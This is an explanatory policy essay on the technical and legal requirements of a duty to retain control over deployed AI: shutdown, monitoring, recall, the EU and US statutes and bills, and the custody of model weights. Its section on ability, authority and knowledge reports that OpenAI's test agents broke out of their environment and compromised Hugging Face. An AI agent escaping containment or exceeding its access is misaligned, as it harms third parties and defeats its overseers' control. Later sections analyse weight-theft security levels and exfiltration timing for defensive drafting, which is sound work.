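# What a legal duty to retain control over a deployed AI would require technically

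## What it means to keep control of a deployed model

A legal duty to retain control over a deployed AI model would require the firm that built or runs it to remain able to watch it, change it, stop it and take it back after release. Such duties predate computing. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. But while a train is in one place and has a driver, an AI model is a file that many parties can copy and run at the same time. The power to stop it lies with whoever controls the machines that hold the copies.

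### Models, safeguards and agents

Most of the models that lawmakers have in mind are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The developer (the firm that trains the model, which EU law calls the "provider") runs a very large body of text through a learning procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model produces useful language. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Running the model is called inference. During inference, the hardware uses the weights to compute an output from a user's request, or prompt.

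Ordinary inference does not change a model's weights, so a deployed model stays the same unless the developer replaces the file that contains them. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot update Claude like conventional software and instead trains a new model to replace the old one (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

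Developers build safeguards around a model's weights. The court described three layers in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model itself to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and in some cases intervene. A usage policy, which customers accept by contract, forbids certain applications. The real-time layer often relies on classifiers, programs that sort requests or outputs into permitted and suspect. Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were the same model with different safeguards, according to Perez. The public received Fable 5, whose classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

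The effects of training are the only safeguards copied along with a model's weights. Someone who obtains just the weights does not get the classifiers and has not agreed to a usage policy.

Many models now take actions as well as generate text. Perez defines an agentic AI system as one with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously, with limited human involvement. Such systems can do this because they have direct access to tools such as code, file systems, browsers and outside services. An agent can sell off an investment portfolio or erase a file system, whereas a plain chatbot could only describe how. Tool access complicates control because the model may run on one company's servers while its actions run through a second company's software under a third company's credentials. Stopping the model does not necessarily stop a transfer or batch job it has already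 started.

### Who holds which power

Deployment takes five main forms. In a hosted deployment, either the developer or a cloud partner runs the model, and users reach it over a network. In a customer-run deployment, a copy of the weights runs on hardware the customer controls, either with an outside connection or on an isolated network. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The table compares these forms on four powers and shows what each party can technically do, regardless of what a contract or statute permits.

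| Form of deployment | See how people use it | Change the model | Stop it | Delete copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for one user or for all | Developer |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Cloud partner, if it keeps records; developer only if the partner shares them | Developer supplies a new version; cloud partner installs it | Cloud partner, on its own decision or at the developer's request | Cloud partner, for the copies it hosts |
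| Customer-run, connected | Customer; developer only if the software reports back | Customer, usually by installing what the developer supplies | Customer; developer only if it built in a remote means | Customer; developer only if it built in a remote means |
| Customer-run, isolated network | Customer and its contractors | Customer and its contractors, with replacements from the developer | Customer and its contractors | Customer and its contractors |
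| Open-weight release | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone with a copy | Each holder, for that copy only | Each holder, for that copy only |

The top row of the table is what people usually picture when they speak of an off switch. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that a switch-off power applies fully only to hosted models with unpublished weights, because the vendor can patch or restrict the model or revoke access to it. Even this holds only as long as no copy of the weights has leaked. A stolen copy belongs in the bottom row, however tightly the developer controls its own servers.

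A developer that offers a model through a cloud partner has to work through that partner to control it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. A developer therefore needs AWS to replace or withdraw a model on Bedrock. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend an individual customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the terms or fails to answer its enquiries.

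Access to data on how customers use models on Bedrock has changed within months. For models before Fable 5, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) then reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. The launch version of AWS's *Data retention* page set the same condition. Under the page's later terms, which cover Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and may review it, but Anthropic receives none of it. Anthropic therefore gained and then lost access to data on Fable 5's use through a change in data terms. Customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme have zero data retention until December 31, 2026, which means that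 AWS doesn't write their prompts or outputs to durable storage, so a legal duty to monitor can't rely on the host always having a log.

When customers run a model themselves, the developer gives them a copy of the model file. Poolside, an AI developer, documents an arrangement in which its models run on graphics processors inside the customer's own installation. The developer can keep some control if the machine is connected, for instance by requiring the copy to get renewed permission at intervals and to stop if none arrives. The developer has to build in this check before delivery, and a customer with full control of the hardware may be able to remove it.

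None of that works on an isolated network, as the public record of one dispute shows in unusual detail. In early 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In a memorandum, the Department argued that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the administrative record to explain how. On the undisputed evidence, Anthropic delivers the model to the Department or to a prime contractor and after that cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The government version has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Cloud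 providers and the Department run their own tests on any new model before it goes into operational use. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, also makes the point that the company's influence ends at delivery.

Anthropic had an incentive to stress how little it controls, so its account deserves some caution, but the government offered no evidence to contradict it in the district court. The wider dispute remains open. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court upheld a designation under a different statute on September 25, 2026, holding that balancing the risks of new technology was up to the Secretary of War, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13.

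The case is awkward for anyone drafting a duty of control, because Anthropic's best defence against the charge of being a potential saboteur was that it could neither see nor stop its own model. If the law required developers to keep those powers, the same facts would show that Anthropic had broken it. The Department also treated a supplier's ability to switch off the model as a threat, and other buyers with sensitive operations may well do the same. The duty could instead fall on whoever runs the model, since the Department and its contractors held all four powers throughout. That would keep somebody in control, but it would give the developer no way to act if the customer misused the model.

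After an open-weight release, nobody has power over all copies of the model. Each person who downloads the file can run, retrain or delete only their own copy. Maldonado concludes that the most useful time to intervene is before publication, which is also when any required evaluation should take place. After publication, the developer can still release a corrected version, and websites that distribute the file can take it down, but neither step affects copies already on other people's machines.

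### Ability, authority and knowledge

The table covers only one sense of "control". Someone has *technical ability* over a model if they can issue a command that will halt or change it. They have *legal authority* if a statute, a contract or ownership entitles them to issue that command, or to make somebody else issue it. They have *knowledge* if they know enough about what the model is doing to see when the command is needed. A duty worded only as "retain control" does not specify which of these it requires.

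A developer can have some legal authority over a deployed model without having technical control of it, as Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War shows. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department's platform partners had agreed to it, so Anthropic could object to a breach of contract. But the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used the model. If someone had broken the policy on a classified system, Anthropic could not have stopped them and would probably never have found out.

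A developer can also have the power to stop a model's use but lack the information to use that power properly. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company could cut off any user but could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran the agents itself and needed nobody's permission to halt them. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents, by Perez's account.

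Perez also tried to measure which element tends to be missing. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database, under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element varied with the harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the technical capacity was mostly absent. The 80 percent figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, because faults caught early are less likely to enter a database of harms. The difference between kinds of harm is more useful to a drafter, since it suggests that an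 engineering rule would do little about fraud that people were able but not required to stop, and that a rule about authority would do little about a robot without a working brake.

Perez splits the knowledge element into two questions: what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and whose judgement of that evidence counts. The parties to the June 2026 dispute disagreed on both.

### The capacities a duty would cover

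Technically, a duty to retain control requires five capacities. *Custody* means knowing where every copy of the weights is and being able to prevent further copying; without it, the responsible firm can apply the other capacities only to the copies it knows about. *Monitoring* means observing use closely enough to notice when something has gone wrong. *Shutdown* means halting a running system and anything it has started, and leaving it in a state that causes no further harm. *Updates* require a secure way for the developer to replace the model or its safeguards after deployment. *Recall* is an organised effort to correct, disable or take back copies already supplied, and to check that this has happened.

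A developer that hosts its own model can in principle have all five capacities, but one that publishes the weights permanently loses custody and cannot shut down or recall the copies that others hold. Most of the difficult drafting concerns the three forms of deployment in between, where the capacities exist but different firms hold them.

Three older bodies of law deal with products after they leave the maker's possession. Export controls are the natural comparison for custody, because they restrict who may receive a sensitive item or technology and often where the recipient may send it next. Medical device recalls are the comparison for correction and withdrawal, because a manufacturer must find and fix or remove devices that hospitals already own and patients may depend on. Arms agreements are the comparison for copies that someone else runs, because a supplier state can make a sale conditional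 on continuing checks of where the weapons are and how the buyer uses them.

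## Writing the duty: what laws and bills require now

Some laws on stopping AI let an authority order a firm to halt a system, while others require the firm to have a means of halting it before any order comes. A duty to retain control depends mainly on the second kind, because an order achieves nothing if the firm cannot carry it out. Legislatures have written very few laws of that kind.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes in the United States, Europe and Asia to technical standards and companies' safety policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. He defined the term fairly generously, counting powers to order a halt and duties to carry one out as well as requirements to build in the capacity to stop. But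 only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system that is running. The requirements in the other four apply to a service, a licence or a flow of illegal content.

Seven in forty somewhat overstates the scarcity. The forty include thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counted separately, and a dozen international texts, standards and company policies, most of which could never have bound anyone. Counting the chatbot statutes as one entry and keeping only national and regional instruments gives seven of sixteen. More importantly, the seven require little in advance. Only the AI Act obliges anyone to provide, before something goes wrong, a means of stopping a running system.

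### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they are built on. Its requirements for stopping a system apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. An AI agent with access to someone's files and bank account is therefore not high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

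Paragraph 4(e) of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider may build the measure into the system, when technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to put in place. The overseers act for the deployer, and no public authority has the power to use the stop procedure.

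The act does not define a safe state (roughly, one that causes no further harm). Almost any halt is safe for software that ranks job applications, but for an agent halfway through a series of bank transfers, somebody has to decide whether to cancel the remaining transfers, finish them or leave them for a person to sort out. Article 14 gives the provider no rule for choosing.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people follow the provider's instructions. Article 3(16) defines recall broadly, as any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Disabling is the part that matters for AI, because returning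 a file achieves little when the customer can copy it first.

These duties fall on the provider, but who counts as the provider can change. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, and the original firm ceases to be one. Perez points out that the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop the system, because the original firm may still be running the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original firm to give its successor technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, but does not list help with a shutdown. A drafter could fix this by adding a duty to halt the system at the new provider's request.

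For general-purpose models, Article 93(1)(c) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the article says "request", a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the article does not require providers to prepare for these measures, so the Commission could request a recall that the developer of an open-weight model has no means of carrying out. What recalling a model involves is also unclear, because Article 3(16) defines recall for systems made available to deployers, not for models.

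The Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes slightly further. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose systemic risks are not acceptable, though each signatory judges for itself what is acceptable. The code's list of systemic risks includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

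Much of this does not apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e), stop button | Provider of a high-risk system | Applies from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
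| Article 20, corrective action | Provider of a high-risk system | Same dates |
| Article 26(5), suspension of use | Deployer of a high-risk system | Same dates |
| Article 3(16), definition of recall | Nobody by itself | Has applied since February 2, 2025 |
| Article 93(1)(c), withdrawal or recall of a model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Has applied since August 2, 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | Signatories | Voluntary |
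| Article 5(1a), safeguards against illegal sexual images | Provider of any AI system that can foreseeably make them | Has applied since December 2, 2026 |

Even after the later dates, high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules began to apply are exempt unless their design has since changed significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

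The rule in the last row of the table is the closest current EU law comes to a general duty of continuing control, although it covers only one kind of harm. Under the EU's amendments, a provider may not market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must prevent such output and also "correct observed or reported misuse", so the provider's duty continues after release.

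How much a provider has to do depends on how it released the system. An explanatory recital suggests that "providers retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, could run reporting channels and follow up cases of misuse. Corrective measures need only be reasonable given the release strategy, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. This spares open-weight developers a duty they could not perform, but it also lets a firm reduce its later obligations by giving up control at the start, which is an odd incentive for a safety law. The prevention requirement limits the effect of this incentive, because every provider must meet it before release.

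### Korea, Vietnam and California's vetoed bill

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has contained an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. According to Perez, Article 60 lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or service provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only *recommend* that firms install a shutdown function. A firm that ignored the recommendation could argue that it had good cause to refuse the request because it had nothing to activate. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, requires operators to manage risks and respond to accidents. It doesn't require a shutdown function, but it does provide for research funding on how to build one.

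Vietnam's law has a similar weakness. Article 12, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to "promptly apply technical measures" to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Deployers and users must report the incident and help. The state may also require a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any national law he examined. But a developer breaches Article 12 only when an incident has happened and it cannot respond, so an inspector who found beforehand that the developer had no way to suspend its system could not cite a breach of that article.

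California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as halting a covered model's training, as well as the operation of the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too, in specified circumstances.

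The phrase about control of derivatives limited the duty to copies that the developer could reach anyway, so a developer could shrink the duty by handing copies to others. Without the phrase, the developer of an open-weight model would have been in breach from the first download. The same trade-off appears in the EU's recital, and anyone writing a capability rule has to resolve it. SB 1047 also used "promptly" without a time limit, so a court would have had to decide whether ten minutes or three days was prompt enough.

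### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is the most direct attempt at a capability rule since then. It would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require certain firms, by rule, to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the firm or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
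- shut the technology down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a technology down differs from stopping its inference. One sensible reading is that a shutdown also covers the surrounding software and jobs an agent has already started. A developer could just as easily conclude that one switch satisfies both requirements.

In writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme with measures matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. These include slowing inference, limiting access or computing power, disabling a particular capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a requirement that developers be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, but the bill would only require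 the Secretary to consider throttling. The measures would take different amounts of engineering work. Cutting off access takes one control where requests arrive, whereas falling back to an earlier version means keeping the old weights, enough hardware to run them and customer software that still works with them.

Two thresholds determine which firms the bill covers. The technology must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at prevailing US cloud computing prices. The firm and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

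If the price of computing falls, a training run that would cost $110 million today will fall below the cost threshold, even though the resulting model will be just as capable. The revenue test is worse if "such technology" means a particular model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025, and the duty could not have applied to it before 2027. This problem goes away if the phrase means a firm's whole line of models. The bill should specify which meaning applies, because regulators know least about new models.

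A developer that only publishes weights would probably not be a covered entity. To be covered, a firm must operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, and must also offer it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A download page is not much like a hosted service, since users run the model without the publisher's further involvement. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn far less than $500 million from them. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how firms make model weights available. A later rule could therefore cover open-weight developers, though they would still be unable to comply. A cloud company that hosted the same open-weight model and earned enough from it would meet the definition, and it could stop the copies it hosts.

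For copies that customers run, the bill may instead cover too much. A covered firm must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", with no exception for copies that somebody else runs. Read literally, this would require Anthropic to be able to halt the copies of Claude on the Department of War's isolated networks, an ability the Department regards as a security threat. Limiting the duty to what the developer controls, as SB 1047 did, would avoid this conflict, but then nobody would have a duty to be able to stop those copies unless the bill also gave that duty to the customer.

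The bill also does not cover models that a firm uses only internally. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, yet the bill might not have covered that breach. The breach began inside a structured test, which the bill's definition of an incident excludes, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone.

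The bill also sets no standard of performance. Its only time limit for a halt is "as soon as practicable" after an emergency order, and it specifies no required success rate. The binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, while the department's standards on how to shut a system down are voluntary and due after 180 days. A firm would also have 30 days from discovery to fix a "technical defect" before it counted as a violation. That is reasonable for a fault found in a routine test, but on its face the allowance would also cover a switch that failed when someone needed it.

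### Other proposals and the law of liability

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place. The bill's treatment of state law matters for a duty of control because states may well legislate on such a duty before Congress does.

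*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers and a government power to block the release of unsafe models. The bill had no text yet. The duty would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This might include being able to shut a model down, but a court would have to infer that requirement. The power to block a release would not help with a model already in use.

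California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has returned to the subject since the SB 1047 veto. *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order that calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. Developers would not have to build anything the panel recommended unless legislation or a binding rule required it.

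Without a statute, an injured person might sue, but American product liability law is a weak basis for a duty to recall. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that state courts may follow or reject, makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product in only two situations. Either the government has specifically ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or the seller has chosen to carry one out and done so carelessly. Without such an order, a seller that does nothing is therefore safer on this point than one that recalls a product carelessly. The Restatement also recognises a broader duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after the sale, if the seller can identify the customers and the risk justifies the burden.

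A plaintiff might do better to argue that a model without a working shutdown was defective from the start. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. An off switch is an obvious alternative design for an agent that can move money. However, the Restatement's definition of a product centres on tangible goods, and a model that users reach over a network looks more like a service. But the developer of a hosted model supplies it anew with every request. If the developer learns of a danger and keeps answering requests, the plaintiff can challenge that current conduct without relying on a duty to recall. Neither argument specifies what an engineer must build, and courts would decide that only after someone had been hurt.

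### A worked example

To make a duty to "maintain the ability to shut down" testable, a drafter has to specify which copies the duty covers, how fast and how reliably the shutdown must work, and what evidence will show compliance.

A duty to retain control over "the model" is too vague, because one set of weights may be running in several firms' data centres. Each operator should instead have a duty to control the copies it runs, since it always has the technical ability to halt them. The law can then separately require the developer to supply copies only to operators that accept the same terms. The rule should also cover modified versions, or an operator could escape it with a small amount of extra training.

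**Time.** California's AI Transparency Act gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer that has disabled the required labelling of AI-generated content. Under the AI Act, a national authority can give an operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system. Both deadlines are far too long for an agent that is attacking a network. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, so an hour is a plausible starting point for a hosted model. The drafter must also say when the clock starts and stops. Starting it when the operator receives a valid instruction excludes the time spent deciding whether to issue one. If it stops at the last output from the last copy, actions already under way need a separate deadline.

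A halt that works with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, an operator needs 299 flawless tests, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If one test fails, the total needed rises to 473. An operator can run that many automated tests on single servers, where other machines can take over the work, but not that many drills that halt an entire service. Two flawless full drills show, with the same confidence, only that the halt works at least 22 percent of the time.

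Both kinds of test are still necessary. If the central command stopped working, for example because a password had expired, tests on single servers would not reveal it. Full drills would reveal it but are too rare to support a statistical claim, so an assessor would also have to examine the design.

An operator's statement that it has a shutdown procedure is weak evidence of control. Timestamped records from the machines serving the model are better, as long as neither the model nor the team being tested can edit them. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy from 2022, sets a useful precedent by requiring developers to describe their plan for rolling a system back and how long the rollback takes to reach every endpoint.

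A clause based on these choices might read as follows. The figures are illustrative, and a regulator would want to run trials before setting them.

> 1. An operator of a covered model must keep a current list of every copy it runs, including modified versions, and must be able to halt inference on all of them within 60 minutes of receiving a valid instruction.
> 2. Within four hours of the instruction, the operator must cancel or safely complete every action the model has started, and list any action it cannot cancel.
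> 3. A developer may supply a copy only to an operator that has agreed in writing to paragraphs 1, 2 and 4, and must maintain a tested way to send that operator an instruction.
> 4. Each year the operator must test the halt on at least 299 randomly chosen servers and run at least two drills across the whole deployment. It must store machine-generated records of each test where the model cannot alter them. After any failure it must repair the fault and repeat the tests.

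An operator with fewer than 299 servers could test some of them more than once, but repeated tests on a few machines are less independent than the calculation requires.

The clause applies differently to different forms of deployment. A developer that hosts its own model is the operator and has to meet all four paragraphs. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon is the operator and must be able to halt the model, while the developer needs a reliable way to tell Amazon to do so. On an isolated military network, the customer or its contractor is responsible for halting the model, and the developer gets no remote switch. The Department of War could accept that arrangement more easily than a literal reading of H.R. 9917, but the developer would depend on the customer to follow its instruction to halt.

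The duty remains hard to apply to open-weight models. A publisher cannot obtain written agreements from everyone who downloads a file, so paragraph 3 would in effect prohibit open-weight release of any covered model. A legislature that wants such a ban should enact it openly and defend it. Otherwise, it should exempt published weights from paragraph 3, keep paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 for large firms that host the model, and apply its remaining requirements before publication.

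The drafter also needs to decide what happens when a test fails. A 30-day repair period like the one in H.R. 9917 would encourage operators to look for faults and report them. That period should not apply when a system fails to halt after a real instruction, since an operator could otherwise neglect its switch until it was needed and still have a month to fix it.

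## Keeping custody of the weights, and what export controls teach

The example clause above works only if the operator's list of copies is complete. Custody takes five steps: list every copy, restrict who can read it, limit how fast data can leave, detect copying, and delete copies that are no longer needed.

### Listing the copies

Ordinary engineering work creates most of the copies a firm has to track.

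| Where the copy is | Why it exists | How it drops off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training software saves the model at intervals in case of a crash | Nobody deletes the intermediate versions, many of which are usable models |
| Inference servers | Each group of chips that answers requests needs a full set of weights | Automatic scaling adds and removes copies within minutes |
| Cloud partner | The partner hosts the model for its own customers | The partner adds a region, and only its own records show the new copy |
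| Backups | Recovery after a fault | Backup software copies whole disks, whatever is on them |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | Extra training fits the model to a task or customer | The new file has a new name and different contents |
| Researchers' machines | Experiments | A laptop leaves the building |

The last row describes something that happens in practice. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects labs to confine them increasingly to data centres.

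An inventory entry should give the copy's location, the firm that operates the machine, the person who approved the copy, its purpose and a deletion date. It should also name the parent model, because a modified copy is hard to trace. Engineers normally identify a file by its hash, a short string computed from the entire contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a search for known hashes will find exact copies but miss fine-tuned and compressed ones. Searching for any very large file of numbers and asking its owner to account for it finds more of these modified copies.

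### Five security levels

How much protection the listed copies need depends on who might try to steal them. Most people in the field describe this with a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts;
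3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence services;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

The report identified 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated how feasible each was for different classes of attacker, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

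The FAR.AI speaker notes that labs do not publish where they stand on this scale, so the best evidence is what they disclose about the attackers they plan for. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security around Claude Opus 4, which the company released in May 2025 under its own scale. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request it. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to copy the weights, even if some of its controls would have hindered them. Since RAND's third level includes insiders, Anthropic's 2025 standard probably fell short of it on that point.

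Level 5 is still a plan. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from the leading labs, wants to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft leaves open whether a private firm can vet its staff well enough to resist such an attacker without government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

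A legislature could not simply require level 5 for a model that the public uses, because the draft forbids any connection between the protected network and outside networks. A developer could train a model there and use it for its own research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, but could not answer customers' requests from there. For a public service, the legislature would realistically have to require something weaker, probably around level 3 or 4, and accept that a determined state might still get the weights.

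Securing the weights also leaves the knowledge of how to make them unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. A duty of custody is easier to enforce if it covers only the weights, because they are stored in files that an inspector can look for.

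### Restricting access

Under Anthropic's 2025 controls, an employee who needed the weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. An intruder who stole one employee's password would still need a second person to approve the request, and each request would leave a record for investigators.

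Thiergart and colleagues would go further and move all work that uses the weights, including training, inference and research on the model's internals, into "weight enclaves". An enclave is an isolated part of the network in a single building, and its machines run only software that staff have tested and signed. People outside can send requests to the enclave and get answers, but they can't read the weights.

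Encryption protects stored weights, but it is not enough to protect weights in use, because a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Some chips reduce the exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to reach a chip, so if a law required them on short notice, nobody could buy chips that complied.

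A cloud partner needs equivalent controls. Anthropic requires its partners to have several, including audit logs, approval steps for access and protection against insiders. A developer may not be able to check these controls itself. AWS, for example, keeps developers out of the accounts that hold their models on Bedrock. The cloud partner should therefore open its inventory to an auditor whom both firms accept.

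### What a traffic limit buys and costs

The size of the weights gives a defender one real advantage. If the machines that hold them can send out only a trickle of data, a thief with full control of those machines still has to wait. For a file of *S* bytes and a limit of *r* bits per second, the wait in seconds is

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

because a byte has eight bits. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes), the thief uses the whole connection, and nothing interrupts the transfer. The first two rows below give the basic result, and the others change one assumption at a time.

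| Assumption | Time to copy the weights out |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 10 megabits per second, weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 2.3 days |
| Ten sites with 10 megabits per second each, all compromised | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second, thief uses 5 percent of it to avoid notice | 185 days |

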